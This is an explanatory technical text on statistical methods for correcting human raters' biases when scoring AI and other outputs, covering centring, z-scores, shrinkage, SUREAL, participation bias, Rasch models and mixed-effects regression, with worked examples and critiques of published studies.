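Relying on one expert is defensible when the company wants to apply that expert's standard, a role Coyne calls extension. Her disagreement with other people then doesn't count as error, and the only noise is her inconsistency from day to day. One expert also works well for finding faults. If she reads 300 replies and finds that the chatbot gives the wrong crisis number in 20 of them, that is useful to know, and a second opinion on each reply would add little. When she compares two versions of the same product, her severity cancels out of the comparison.

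Using a single rater is harder to justify when her scores stand in for other people's judgement, such as how helpful patients find the chatbot. In the planning example, if one rater scores 600 prompts, the system's average has a standard error of 0.15 as an estimate of what raters in general would give. Nearly all of that error comes from her personal leanings, and it can't be detected from her ratings alone because there are no other raters' scores to compare them with. Scoring some replies twice would measure her consistency, but not how closely her scores match other people's.

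As a rough check, a second expert can score a random 50 of the replies without seeing the first expert's scores. If the estimated single-rater reliability were 0.40, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.14 to 0.61. That is too wide to set K precisely, but the company would learn that the two experts are far from interchangeable.

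## Adjusting scores by centring, standardising and shrinking

After collecting the ratings, a developer can no longer choose who rates what but can still adjust the scores. The simplest adjustments need only averages and standard deviations, but each can make the scores worse.

### Centring

*Centring* removes severity by comparing each score with the rater's own average. If rater $r$'s scores average $m_r$ and all the scores together average $m$, the centred score is

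$$y'_{ir} = y_{ir} - m_r + m$$

Suppose Ines's scores average 2.8, Ruth's average 3.6, and the overall mean is 3.2. Centring adds 0.4 to each of Ines's scores and subtracts 0.4 from each of Ruth's. If both scored every answer, the ranking of the answers stays the same. Centring matters only when different answers have different raters, but then the raters' averages may differ because the answers they scored differ in quality.

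If one rater scores three answers from a strong system 6, 7 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and another scores three answers from a weak system 3, 4 and 3, centring turns both sets of scores into 4.5, 5.5 and 4.5. This removes the three-point difference between the systems. That difference may have been real, or the second rater may be severe. We can't tell which from these scores because the raters scored no items in common.

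Centring distorts the comparison less when the imbalance is milder. Suppose the strong system's answers are really one point better and each rater scores the same number of answers, but one rater gets 75% of hers from the strong system and the other gets 25%. Centring then shrinks the measured gap between the systems to 0.75 points. Uncentred scores can also mislead, because half of any difference in severity between the two raters becomes part of the gap.

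It is safer to compare raters on items they share. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes how ITU-T P.913, an international standard for judging video quality, does this. The procedure subtracts the item's average from each score, then averages these differences for each rater to estimate her bias. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) does the same for ratings of recorded speech. A rater who happens to get good items no longer looks lenient, because the other raters of those items gave high scores too. However, each item's average includes her own score. With three raters per item, her score makes up a third of the average, so the procedure finds only about two thirds of her bias. Repeating the calculation with the corrected scores recovers more of it, a step that the speech study left for future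 work.

A developer can also create the overlap by giving all the raters the same *calibration set*. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) used 1,000 English machine translations, each paired with an English reference translation. Scores on such a set can be used to adjust each evaluator's scores, but the study's aim was to compare language pairs, so it averaged the calibration scores within each pair and adjusted at that level. The evaluators' actual task was to compare translations with a source text, often in another language, so the method assumes that they apply the same standards to both tasks.

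The shared set also has to be large enough. With the variances used so far (0.1 for severity and 0.5 for the residual), two raters typically differ in severity by 0.45 points. Five shared items would measure that difference with a standard error of 0.45, which is too large to be useful, while 100 would reduce the standard error to 0.10. Even then, using one correction per rater assumes that each rater's severity is constant. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* notes that annotators may change as they tire or get used to the task, and that some errors come from the rating procedure itself.

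### When a rater has scored only a few items

A rater's average is an estimate, and when she has scored few items it depends heavily on which ones she got. In *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, Li and Bampis (2016) show algebraically that each centred score contains the average of the rater's errors, which they can ignore only because their viewers score many videos.

Suppose each answer gets one rater, and each rater scores *n* answers drawn at random. Without centring, the reliability is 0.40, as before. Centring removes the severity but adds the error in the rater's average. The squared correlation between the centred scores and the large-sample values, which is comparable with that 0.40, is then (0.4/0.9) × (1 − 1/n):

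| Answers per rater (n) | Reliability after centring |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

With these variances, centring raises reliability only if each rater scores more than ten answers. In general, this threshold is the total variance of a score divided by the variance of severity, here 1.0/0.1. Centring is therefore a poor choice for crowd workers who each score a handful of answers, unless they differ in severity much more than this. Even with many answers per rater, centring raises reliability only from 0.40 to 0.44, whereas adding a second rater would raise it to 0.57.

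### Standardising

*Standardising* also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, $s_r$, which gives a *z-score*:

$$z_{ir} = \frac{y_{ir} - m_r}{s_r}$$

A z-score of 1 means that the rater scored this item one standard deviation above her own average. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Ines score three answers of quality −2, 0 and 2 without noise. Ruth gives them 1, 3 and 5. Omar, who keeps to the middle of the scale, gives them 2, 3 and 4. Both sets of scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so standardising has removed Omar's centrality. Ines gives them 1, 2 and 4, which become −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. Her z-scores don't match the others' because she would have given the worst answer a 0, but the scale stops at 1, and rescaling can't recover the lost difference.

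Standardising does not solve the problem of the two raters who saw different systems, since their scores of 6, 7, 6 and 3, 4, 3 have identical z-scores. It also exaggerates trivial differences when a rater scores answers of about equal quality, because it divides by that rater's small standard deviation.

With few scores, the standard deviation is even less reliable than the average. If scores follow a normal curve, a standard deviation calculated from three of them is typically off by about half its value, and one from 50 by about 10%. A rater who gives 4, 4 and 5 gets the same z-scores (−0.71, −0.71 and 1.41) as a rater who gives 1, 1 and 5. A rater who gives three 4s has no z-scores, because her standard deviation is zero.

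Standardising has another problem, which scoring more items doesn't fix. A rater's standard deviation includes her noise as well as the real differences between items. Suppose the items have a variance of 0.4, and two raters with the same thresholds have noise variances of 0.2 and 0.8. Their standard deviations are 0.77 and 1.10, so a real difference of one point becomes 1.29 in the consistent rater's z-scores and 0.91 in the noisy rater's. Averaging the z-scores therefore gives the consistent rater 1.4 times as much influence as the noisy one. This is better than equal influence, but the most accurate average would give her four times as much. Li and Bampis conclude that z-scores correct only part of a rater's bias and inconsistency. They also object that z-scores lose the original scale, so readers can't tell whether a system averaging 0.3 is good.

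The speech study's second method addresses centrality differently, by fitting a straight line that relates each rater's scores to the average scores of the recordings she heard. This compares her with other people who rated the same recordings, so the raters don't need to have heard recordings of equal quality.

Standardising is safest when every rater sees the same mixture of systems. *ELQA* (2022), which studied answers to questions about English usage, did this by having raters score five answers to each question, three from AI systems and two from people. The z-scores could then show which source tended to score above a rater's average, but they do not directly show which answer the rater preferred for a particular question. This is because the calculation does not group answers by question.

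### What normalising does to machine-translation rankings

Riley and colleagues, whose simulated studies of translation systems favoured one rating per item, also tested whether adjusting the scores made the rankings more repeatable. Their scores count errors, so higher scores are worse and a harsh rater's large numbers dominate an average. They compared unadjusted scores with z-scores and with two methods that multiply each rater's scores by a constant. The first gave all raters the same mean. The second did the same, then gave more weight to raters who had found more errors, on the theory that experts seldom report false errors but often miss real ones.

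Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but not always by much. When the same rater scored all the systems' translations of a document, the improvement for German was quite small in large studies and larger in small ones, and the improvement for Chinese was modest. That design already cancels each rater's harshness, so standardising mainly corrects differences in how widely raters spread their scores.

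The improvement was larger in badly designed studies, where a few raters did most of the rating or some raters saw more of one system than another. When the systems' outputs were spread across raters, equalising the means helped almost as much as z-scores, and weighting by errors found helped little. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", because the largest gains come in designs they advise against. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows them in standardising its scores.

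The test measured whether a repeated study would rank the systems the same way, and Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could still be biased. Their raters also scored far more items than most raters do. In the largest simulated studies with one rating per item, each German rater scored nearly 400 translated documents on average, enough to estimate the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores well.

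### Shrinking an average towards the mean

Centring and standardising correct for habits of the rater. *Shrinkage* corrects for the uncertainty of an average, by moving it towards the mean of all the items. The question is how far. Suppose the adjusted score is $\mu + w(\bar{y}_i - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the grand mean and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. The item's average is its large-sample value, $\mu + a_i$, plus an error $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/K$. The adjusted score is then wrong by $w\varepsilon_i - (1-w)a_i$, and its average squared error across items is

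$$(1-w)^2\sigma_a^2 + \frac{w^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K}$$

The first term is the harm done by moving items that really differ from the mean, and the second is the rater error that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/K} = R_K$$

The best $w$ is thus the reliability of the average:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{grand mean} + R_K \times (\text{item average} - \text{grand mean})$$

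With three raters and a reliability of two thirds (0.67), an average of 4.6 and a grand mean of 3.5 give an adjusted score of 3.5 + 0.67 × 1.1, or 4.23. That is also the best available prediction of what new raters would give the item. The typical error falls most when there are few raters:

| Raters (K) | Typical error of the plain average | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
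| 3 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Despite this improvement, shrinkage makes scores for unusual items less accurate. Over many repetitions, an answer with a large-sample value of 4.8 would have three-rater scores averaging 4.8 before adjustment but only 4.37 after it. With three raters, shrinkage increases the typical error for any item more than one point from the grand mean, about 11% of items in this example. A developer looking for rare, outstanding or dangerous outputs may care most about those items.

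Adjusted scores vary less across items than large-sample values do, whereas plain averages vary more. In the earlier example with a grand mean of 3, 5.7% of items had a large-sample value above 4 and 9.8% had a plain average above 4, but only 2.6% would have an adjusted score above 4. Shrinkage is meant to improve the estimate for each item, so it can still give the wrong count of items above a cut-off.

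If all the items have the same K, the formula moves their scores towards the mean by the same proportion, so their ranking and their correlation with an automated judge's scores don't change. Unequal K can change the ranking. Suppose one answer has a single rating of 5, another has ten ratings that average 4.6, and the grand mean is 3.5. The first shrinks to 3.5 + 0.40 × 1.5, or 4.10, and the second to 3.5 + 0.87 × 1.1, or 4.46. The second answer now ranks higher because there is much more evidence that it is good.

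If a developer shrinks the scores of two systems' answers towards a common mean, the real gap between the systems shrinks as well. With a reliability of 0.67, a gap of 0.3 points becomes 0.2, even when the developer has measured it precisely over hundreds of answers. Shrinking each score towards its own system's mean avoids this. The result also depends on the estimate of reliability. If single-rater reliability were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the 4.6 would shrink to 3.97 rather than 4.23.

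Shrinkage can also improve centring when a rater has scored few items. The developer subtracts only the part of the rater's deviation from the grand mean that is probably due to severity. With the variances above, and each rater scoring a random set of items that nobody else scores, that part is *n*/(*n* + 9) of the deviation after *n* scores, which is a quarter after three scores and 92% after 100.

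*Undertone* (2026) applies the same principle to a person's taste in images. It predicts a rating from measured features of the image, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much the person cares about it. Ten ratings are too few to determine these weights, so the method first uses other people's ratings to estimate the typical weights and how weights vary between people. It starts a new person at the typical weights and moves towards their own as their ratings arrive. With a single weight and a constant feature, its formula reduces to the one derived above. Other methods shrink a whole distribution of ratings instead of its average.

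### Weighting raters by their consistency

Engineers who test video quality use a method that estimates each viewer's bias and inconsistency together with the quality of the videos. It is known by the name of Netflix's free software for it, SUREAL (Subjective Recovery Analysis). *Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019) traces the underlying model to a 2014 paper that added a bias for each viewer, and a 2015 extension in which the size of the error depends on the viewer and the video. Li and Bampis devised a way to estimate all of this without having people watch the same videos repeatedly. Li, Bampis and colleagues later simplified the model to

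$$y_{ir} = t_i + b_r + v_r z_{ir}$$

where $t_i$ is the item's quality, $b_r$ is the rater's bias (negative for a severe rater), $v_r$ is her inconsistency and $z_{ir}$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable, which means maximising

$$\sum_{i,r} \left[ -\log v_r - \frac{(y_{ir} - t_i - b_r)^2}{2v_r^2} \right]$$

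Adding a point to every item's quality and taking a point off every rater's bias would fit the scores equally well, so the method requires the biases to sum to zero. It therefore can't detect a panel that is severe as a whole. The faster of the two published procedures works as follows:

1. Start with each item's plain average and each rater's average distance from those averages.
2. Subtract the current quality and bias from each score. The standard deviation of what is left of a rater's scores is her inconsistency.
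3. Recalculate each item's quality as a weighted average of the scores after removing bias, with weights of $1/v_r^2$.
4. Recalculate each rater's bias, and repeat from step 2 until the qualities stop changing.

If three raters have inconsistencies of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, their weights are 4, 4 and 0.44. Suppose their scores for an answer, after removing bias, are 4, 4 and 1. The plain average is 3.0 and the weighted average is 3.84, because the third rater has only 5% of the weight.

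SUREAL is good at finding raters whose scores are worthless. In one Netflix dataset, a software fault had shuffled four viewers' scores among the videos. SUREAL estimated very high inconsistency for all four, while ITU-R BT.500, an older standard for rejecting unreliable viewers, caught only three. But in Li and Bampis's simulations, the method had no advantage when random errors were spread over everyone's scores, because giving some raters less weight can't remove such errors.

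Li, Bampis and colleagues also compared their model, SUREAL, with plain averaging and the two ITU standards on 22 datasets. SUREAL fit the scores best in every dataset, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and gave the narrowest confidence intervals. The methods produced very similar quality scores in laboratory tests but differed more in a small crowdsourced pre-test with about 20 ratings per video. In the full crowdsourced test, with about 290 ratings per video, the researchers recalculated each method's scores from a random 10% of the ratings. SUREAL's scores changed the least from those it produced with the full data. No true quality scores exist for these videos, so this result shows that SUREAL is consistent but not that it is accurate.

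Later studies have used SUREAL with similarly large panels. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024) used a version that also estimates how hard each video is to judge. In *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025), Zheng, Chen and colleagues had 45 people each rate 160 videos. The raters' estimated biases and inconsistencies varied widely, and Zheng and colleagues treated the quality scores from SUREAL as ground truth.

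With three raters, the procedure can fail by giving one rater nearly all the weight. A rater with slightly more weight pulls the estimated qualities towards her own scores, which makes her seem more consistent and increases her weight again. When K equally consistent raters score every item, each round multiplies a small excess in one rater's weight by about 2/(K − 1). With 21 raters the factor is 0.1, and the excess quickly disappears. With three it is 1, so the excess persists and chance differences add to it. Two raters who score every item always start out equally far from their average, so the procedure cannot identify which of them is noisier.

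The Netflix tests may show this problem. Li, Bampis and colleagues simulated data from their own model and checked how often its 95% confidence intervals contained the true quality. The intervals did so 92% to 94% of the time for most datasets, but 68% of the time for one. That dataset also had by far the widest intervals under plain averaging, which suggests it had few ratings per video. The procedure took 55 rounds on average for that dataset, instead of the usual 10 to 19.

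The model also has no term for centrality. Omar's scores are too low for excellent items and too high for terrible ones, so the model would treat him as inconsistent and reduce his weight, even if he ranks the items reliably. It would also reduce the weight of a rater with unusual but steady taste. That may be acceptable for judging video compression, but not for a panel meant to represent a community. Other models estimate the thresholds between categories, which allows for raters like Omar.

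### When ratings are missing for a reason

SUREAL leaves missing scores out of its sums. This works if the reason a score is missing is unrelated to what the score would have been, as when the developer assigns items at random. It fails when people choose whether to respond, for example by clicking a feedback button under a chatbot's answer.

Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, give a simple example. Half the people would score something 1 and half would score it 2, so the true average is 1.5. Everyone who would give a 1 responds, but those who would give a 2 respond only with probability *q*. As the number of people grows, the average of the observed scores tends to

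$$\frac{1 + 2q}{1 + q}$$

At *q* = 0.2, 100 people produce about fifty 1s and ten 2s, with an average of 1.17. Adding more people would not bring the average closer to 1.5. Neither centring nor shrinkage would help, because the observed scores don't show who stayed silent.

Guo and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require knowing why people stayed silent. It assumes only that, whatever score people would give, at least a known share *q* of them respond. For cases where the number of silent people is unknown, their *Polarizing-Averaging Aggregator* works in three steps:

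1. Find the lowest plausible average by supposing that dissatisfied people were the reluctant ones. Keep the counts of low scores, multiply the counts of high scores by *q*, and take the average.
2. Find the highest plausible average by doing the reverse.
3. Report the midpoint.

The first two steps each use the dividing line between low and high scores that makes the result most extreme. With fifty 1s, ten 2s and *q* = 0.2, the lowest plausible average is 1.04 and the highest is 1.50. Their midpoint is 1.27, which is closer to the truth than the raw average of 1.17 but still much too low.

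Guo and colleagues prove that, with a very large number of raters, no other method has a smaller worst-case error. That error can still be large. On a scale with *m* categories it is

$$\frac{(m-1)(1-q)}{2(1+q)}$$

or 1.33 points on a 5-point scale at *q* = 0.2, and 0.22 points at *q* = 0.8. The worst case arises when the observed scores split evenly between the two ends of the scale. Reporting the range from the first two steps would often be more informative than its midpoint.

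When the developer knows how many people did not respond, a second method, the *Balanced Extremes Aggregator*, fills in the missing scores with a mixture of the lowest and highest possible scores. It sets the proportions based on how many people gave each of those two scores.

Guo and colleagues tested both methods on hotel ratings, using guests' private survey answers as the truth and their public reviews as the observed scores. On a 7-point version of the scale, the true average was 5.53 and the reviews averaged 5.75. The first method gave 5.66, removing about two fifths of the error. The second gave 6.03, which was less accurate than making no correction, possibly because real ratings are less extreme than the worst case it is designed for. The test used one dataset and one value of *q*, 0.3, which the researchers set somewhat below the known overall response rate of about 49%.

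*Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (2015) instead uses the pattern of missing ratings as evidence of a film's quality. The method assumes that how often people choose to rate a film is related to how good it is, estimates the strength of that relationship, and adjusts the films' scores accordingly. It requires many items and would mislead where people choose what to rate for reasons unrelated to quality. A developer who can get ratings from even a small random sample of the people who didn't rate can measure the bias directly.

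## Models that estimate each rater's severity and use of the scale

Models from educational testing estimate each rater's thresholds together with the quality of the items, so they can adjust for a rater like Omar, who keeps to the middle of the scale. They can correct more than centring or standardising can, but they require estimating many more quantities and depend heavily on which raters scored which items.

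### The many-facet Rasch model

The best known of them is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which John Linacre published in 1989. The facets are the things that affect a score, here the item, the criterion and the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs in this form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)} = q_i - \delta_c - \rho_r - \tau_{rk}$$

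The left side is the *log-odds* of category $k$ over the category below it, the logarithm of how many times likelier the rater is to choose $k$ than $k-1$. It is zero when the two are equally likely. Its unit is the *logit*, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by 2.7. The right side has four terms:

- $q_i$ is the quality of item $i$.
- $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of criterion $c$. It is high if good scores are hard to get on that criterion.
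- $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$.
- $\tau_{rk}$ is the same rater's threshold between categories $k-1$ and $k$.

Suppose there is one criterion, with a difficulty of 0, and Ruth has a severity of 0 and a threshold of 0.5 between scores of 3 and 4. For an answer of quality 0, her log-odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are −0.5, so she gives about 61 scores of 4 for every 100 scores of 3. Ines has the same thresholds but a severity of 1, so her log-odds are −1.5 and she gives about 22 scores of 4 for every 100 scores of 3.

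The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer an answer's quality from its score. With the thresholds from the earlier example, Ruth's average score reaches 4 at a quality of 1.2, Omar's at 2.0, and Ines's at 2.2. A single 4 from Omar or Ines is therefore evidence of a better answer than a 4 from Ruth.

A threshold here is the quality at which a rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring categories. This differs slightly from its meaning in the ordered-probit model, and these thresholds can be out of order. If a rater hardly ever gives a 2, an answer has to be quite good before she is more likely to give it a 2 than a 1, but even a poor answer is more likely to get a 3 than a 2. Her threshold between 2 and 3 is then lower than her threshold between 1 and 2.

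In the simplest version of the model, all raters share one set of thresholds, so only their severities differ. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, write that neither this version nor the one with separate thresholds compensates for centrality. That is true of shared thresholds, but separate thresholds affect the estimated quality, as Omar's score of 4 shows.

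### What widely spaced thresholds mean

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contradict themselves about how centrality, the tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, affects a rater's thresholds. They first write that raters who avoid the ends have thresholds close together, and that raters who use the whole scale have thresholds further apart. A few lines later they treat a large standard deviation of a rater's thresholds, which means the thresholds are widely spaced, as the sign of centrality.

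The second statement is right. Jin and Eckes explain that a central rater puts a wide range of performances into the middle categories, which pushes the lower thresholds down and the higher ones up. Eckes and Jin (2021) give the same explanation in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*. Omar's thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 1.1 for Ruth's. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the correct direction when they interpret their own data, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

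The standard deviation can still mislead, because it ignores the order of the thresholds. If Ruth's thresholds were reversed, to run 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, their standard deviation would still be 1.1. But a rater with those thresholds would give a middling answer a 1 or a 5 in 77% of ratings, compared with 11% for Ruth. To detect extreme rating, it is therefore better to check the thresholds themselves or count how often each rater used each category.

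Kuan-Yu Jin and Wen-Chung Wang proposed a more economical model in 2018. It gives all raters the same thresholds and multiplies them by a personal weight $\omega_r$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)} = q_i - \delta_c - \rho_r - \omega_r\tau_k$$

If the shared thresholds are Ruth's, her weight is 1 and Omar's is 2. On a 7-point scale, this model needs one centrality weight per rater instead of six thresholds, but it can't represent other habits, such as never giving a 2. According to Eckes and Jin, the model recovered the true values well in simulations by Jin and Wang when raters differed in centrality, while the severity-only model gave biased estimates. When the raters didn't differ, the extra weights did little harm. The correction is modest in real examinations. In one analysis described by Jin and Eckes, adding the weights moved examinees by an average of about five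 ranks in a writing test and three in a speaking test.

### Estimation and linkage

The analyst knows only the scores, and has to estimate everything on the right side of the formula at once. One common procedure goes like this:

1. Treat all the raters as equally severe and give each item a provisional quality based on its total score.
2. Use the formula to calculate the average score to expect from each rater for each item she scored.
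3. If a rater's actual total is lower than her expected total, raise her severity. If it is higher, lower it. Adjust the qualities and difficulties in the same way, and the thresholds according to how often each category occurs.
4. Repeat until the actual and expected totals match.

If an item gets the top score from every rater on every criterion, its quality has no best estimate, because a higher value always makes those scores more probable. The software needs a special rule or a prior to produce a finite estimate. This will happen often with one to three raters and mostly good outputs.

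These models can separate severe raters from poor items only if overlapping ratings connect all the raters, which is called *linkage*. Suppose Ruth and Omar score answers 1 to 100, and Ines and a fourth rater score answers 101 to 200. If we add 1 to the severity of Ines and the fourth rater, and 1 to the quality of every answer they scored, the predicted scores don't change. More ratings with the same division of answers would therefore not help.

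Raters can be linked indirectly. If Ruth shares some items with Omar, and Omar shares others with Ines, the model can compare Ruth with Ines through Omar. But each link adds error. If each linked pair shares five items, the standard error rises from the 0.45 points calculated earlier for one link to 0.63 for two.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item but warn that this alone is not enough, because three people who score only the same items as each other have no link to other raters. An easy remedy is to rotate the groupings so that each rater shares items with many others.

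Software can also estimate raters' severity even when no two raters score the same items, if it assumes that every rater's items come from the same distribution of quality. The estimates then depend on each rater having received a fair sample of items, as they do with centring.

### When a rater has given few scores

Estimating separate thresholds for each rater requires a lot of data. A rater who has given 20 scores on a 7-point scale may never have given a 1 or a 2, and without further information, her lowest threshold could be anywhere below the worst item she saw.

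A *hierarchical prior* uses the other raters to fill the gap. It treats each rater's threshold as a draw from a normal distribution centred on the typical threshold, $\tau_k$, with a variance $\nu^2$ that describes how much raters differ. The estimate for one rater is then roughly

$$\tau_k + w\,(\hat\tau_{rk} - \tau_k), \qquad w = \frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

where $\hat\tau_{rk}$ is the estimate from her scores alone and SE is its standard error. This is the same shrinkage as for an item's average, applied to the rater.

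Suppose thresholds vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only scores in the two categories on either side of a threshold provide much information about it. With $n$ such scores, evenly split, SE² is at least 4/*n*. At that minimum, a rater with eight such scores has her own estimate weighted by one third. If the typical threshold is −1.5 and her own scores give −4.0, her estimate becomes −2.3. With 100 such scores, the weight would be 0.86 and the estimate −3.7. A rater who is truly unusual therefore gets only part of the correction she needs until she has scored a lot.

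The formula needs a value for $\nu^2$, and a panel of three or five people provides very little evidence about how much raters in general differ. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, therefore advise against estimating a population of raters from a small panel. They recommend independent priors, for which the analyst decides in advance how widely each rater's values are likely to range. These priors still prevent absurd estimates, but with few scores the analyst's choice will partly determine the result, so it is worth trying both a narrower and a wider prior.

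### OpenAI's summaries, adjusted for the rater

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the Rasch model on ratings of news summaries that OpenAI had released from an early study of training with human feedback. The summaries covered 639 articles and came from 17 AI models and two other sources, which were human-written reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

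At least two people scored each of 371 summaries. On these, weighted kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. Most raters gave a great many 7s. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems, a sign of centrality.

Among the AI models, the 11-billion-parameter T5 had the highest average raw score, followed by a model trained on the newspaper summaries and a 6.7-billion-parameter human-feedback model. After the adjustment, this human-feedback model and a smaller one with 1.3 billion parameters ranked above T5 and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresent how the systems compare, because lenient raters had raised some systems' scores, while raters who were harsh or favored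 the middle of the scale had kept others' scores down.

If the new ranking were right, a developer relying on raw averages would have chosen the wrong model. But several features of the method make the ranking doubtful.

The researchers fitted the Rasch model separately to each system's scores, and the results are comparable only if all 19 fits share a scale. Rasch estimates have no natural zero, so every fit needs a rule that sets one. In *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, for example, the task difficulties and the thresholds must each sum to zero, and abilities follow a normal distribution. If each fit to the OpenAI data had set the average quality to zero, all the systems would have had the same average estimated quality. Their averages differed, so the zero presumably came from the raters or the criteria.

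Suppose each system's ratings are fitted separately, with the raters' severities set to average zero in each fit. If system A's raters were one logit more severe on average than system B's, both groups' estimated severities would still average zero, and A would look one logit worse relative to B than it should. Separate fits can correct for differences in severity among the raters of one system, but not for differences between the systems' groups of raters, which the new ranking is supposed to remove.

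The separate fits would share a zero point if the same mix of raters had scored every system and each rater had been equally severe throughout. This may be nearly true, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they were given. But if so, each rater's severity lowered every system's raw average equally, and the raw ranking needed no correction for severity.

Some of the changes in the systems' ranking may come from the use of logits rather than from correcting for raters. Logits stretch the top of the scale, so raising an average score from 6.5 to 6.8 takes a larger gain in quality than raising it from 4.0 to 4.3. Averaging the estimated qualities therefore gives more credit for outstanding summaries than averaging the scores does, even if all the raters are identical. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a model with no rater terms, the larger human-feedback model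 still rose from third place to second, so at least that part of its rise was not due to correcting for raters.

The separate fits may also have removed real opinions. The raters' estimated severity varied from system to system. If Rater 10 thinks less of one model's summaries than his colleagues do, a fit to that model's scores alone will treat his lower scores as severity and adjust for them, even though his view of the model may be reasonable.

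The linkage between raters was also thin. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish consider it sufficient, partly because different raters scored different summaries of the same article. But the formula has no term for the article, and a fit to one system includes only one summary of each article, so the only direct links are the summaries that two or more people scored. There were about 20 of these per system on average (371 divided by 19), and linking 15 raters in pairs takes at least 14. Each fit also had to estimate up to 90 thresholds, six for each rater, from scores that rarely fell in the lower categories. The researchers warn that many of the centrality estimates are based on small samples.

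Scoring four criteria helps less than it seems to. Within systems, the criteria had an average internal consistency of 0.85, which implies a correlation of about 0.59 between any two. Kappa between two people scoring the same criterion was only 0.31 to 0.50. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a rater's general liking for a summary affected all four scores. Many summaries had only one rater, and for those the model can't separate that liking from quality. Mignemi and colleagues add a term for it, but they can estimate it only when several raters score the same items.

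The researchers had no averages from a large number of raters to compare with either ranking. An analyst could partly test the rankings on the 371 summaries with more than one rater by hiding one rater's scores, estimating quality from the rest, and checking whether the adjusted or the raw scores better predict the hidden ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept. The data are enough to show that the 15 raters used the scale differently and that Rater 10's scores should be examined further, but not that the human-feedback models wrote better summaries than T5 or the human authors.

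### Ordinal mixed-effects regression

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also tried a single model with the system as a further facet, but it had no unique solution, probably because each summary belongs to exactly one system. Adding a point to a system's effect and subtracting a point from the quality of each of its summaries changes none of the predicted scores. One way to avoid this is to leave the system out of the formula, fit all 19 systems together, and then average the estimated qualities of each system's summaries.

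*Ordinal mixed-effects regression* avoids the problem by design. It estimates each system's effect directly and treats the raters and prompts as random samples from larger populations, with deviations that average zero. In the version that Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, recommend, the chance of a score of $k$ or lower is

$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \Phi\left(\tau_k - \beta_s - u_r - u_{rs} - v_p - v_{ps}\right)$$

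Here $\beta_s$ is the effect of system $s$, which the developer wants to estimate. The term $u_r$ is rater $r$'s leniency toward all systems, and $u_{rs}$ is her additional leniency toward system $s$. Similarly, $v_p$ is how easy prompt $p$ is for all systems, and $v_{ps}$ is how well it suits system $s$ in particular. Every term except $\beta_s$ and the thresholds comes from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the model automatically shrinks the estimates for raters with few scores toward zero. All raters share the thresholds $\tau_k$, so the standard form corrects for severity but not for centrality.

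Including $u_{rs}$ matters a great deal when there are few raters. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had 60 people score summaries of 100 news articles and fitted a model of this type to the scores. They then used the model to simulate studies in which all the systems were equally good and each summary had three ratings. When the same three people rated everything, ordinary significance tests found a difference in about 40% of trials instead of the expected 5%. These false positives came from the three people's tastes for particular systems, because the tests treated their hundreds of ratings as independent. Severity was not the cause, since each person's severity affected all the systems equally. When 60 people shared the work, the false-positive rate was only about three percentage points above 5%.

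For comparing systems, Steen and Markert, much like Riley and colleagues, recommend collecting one rating per summary and having each rater score all the systems' summaries of the articles assigned to that rater. At the same cost, this was at least as reliable as having several people score each summary, and usually more reliable. But the raters have no summaries in common to link their scores, so a developer who wants corrected scores for individual outputs needs overlapping ratings and can score fewer outputs on the same budget.

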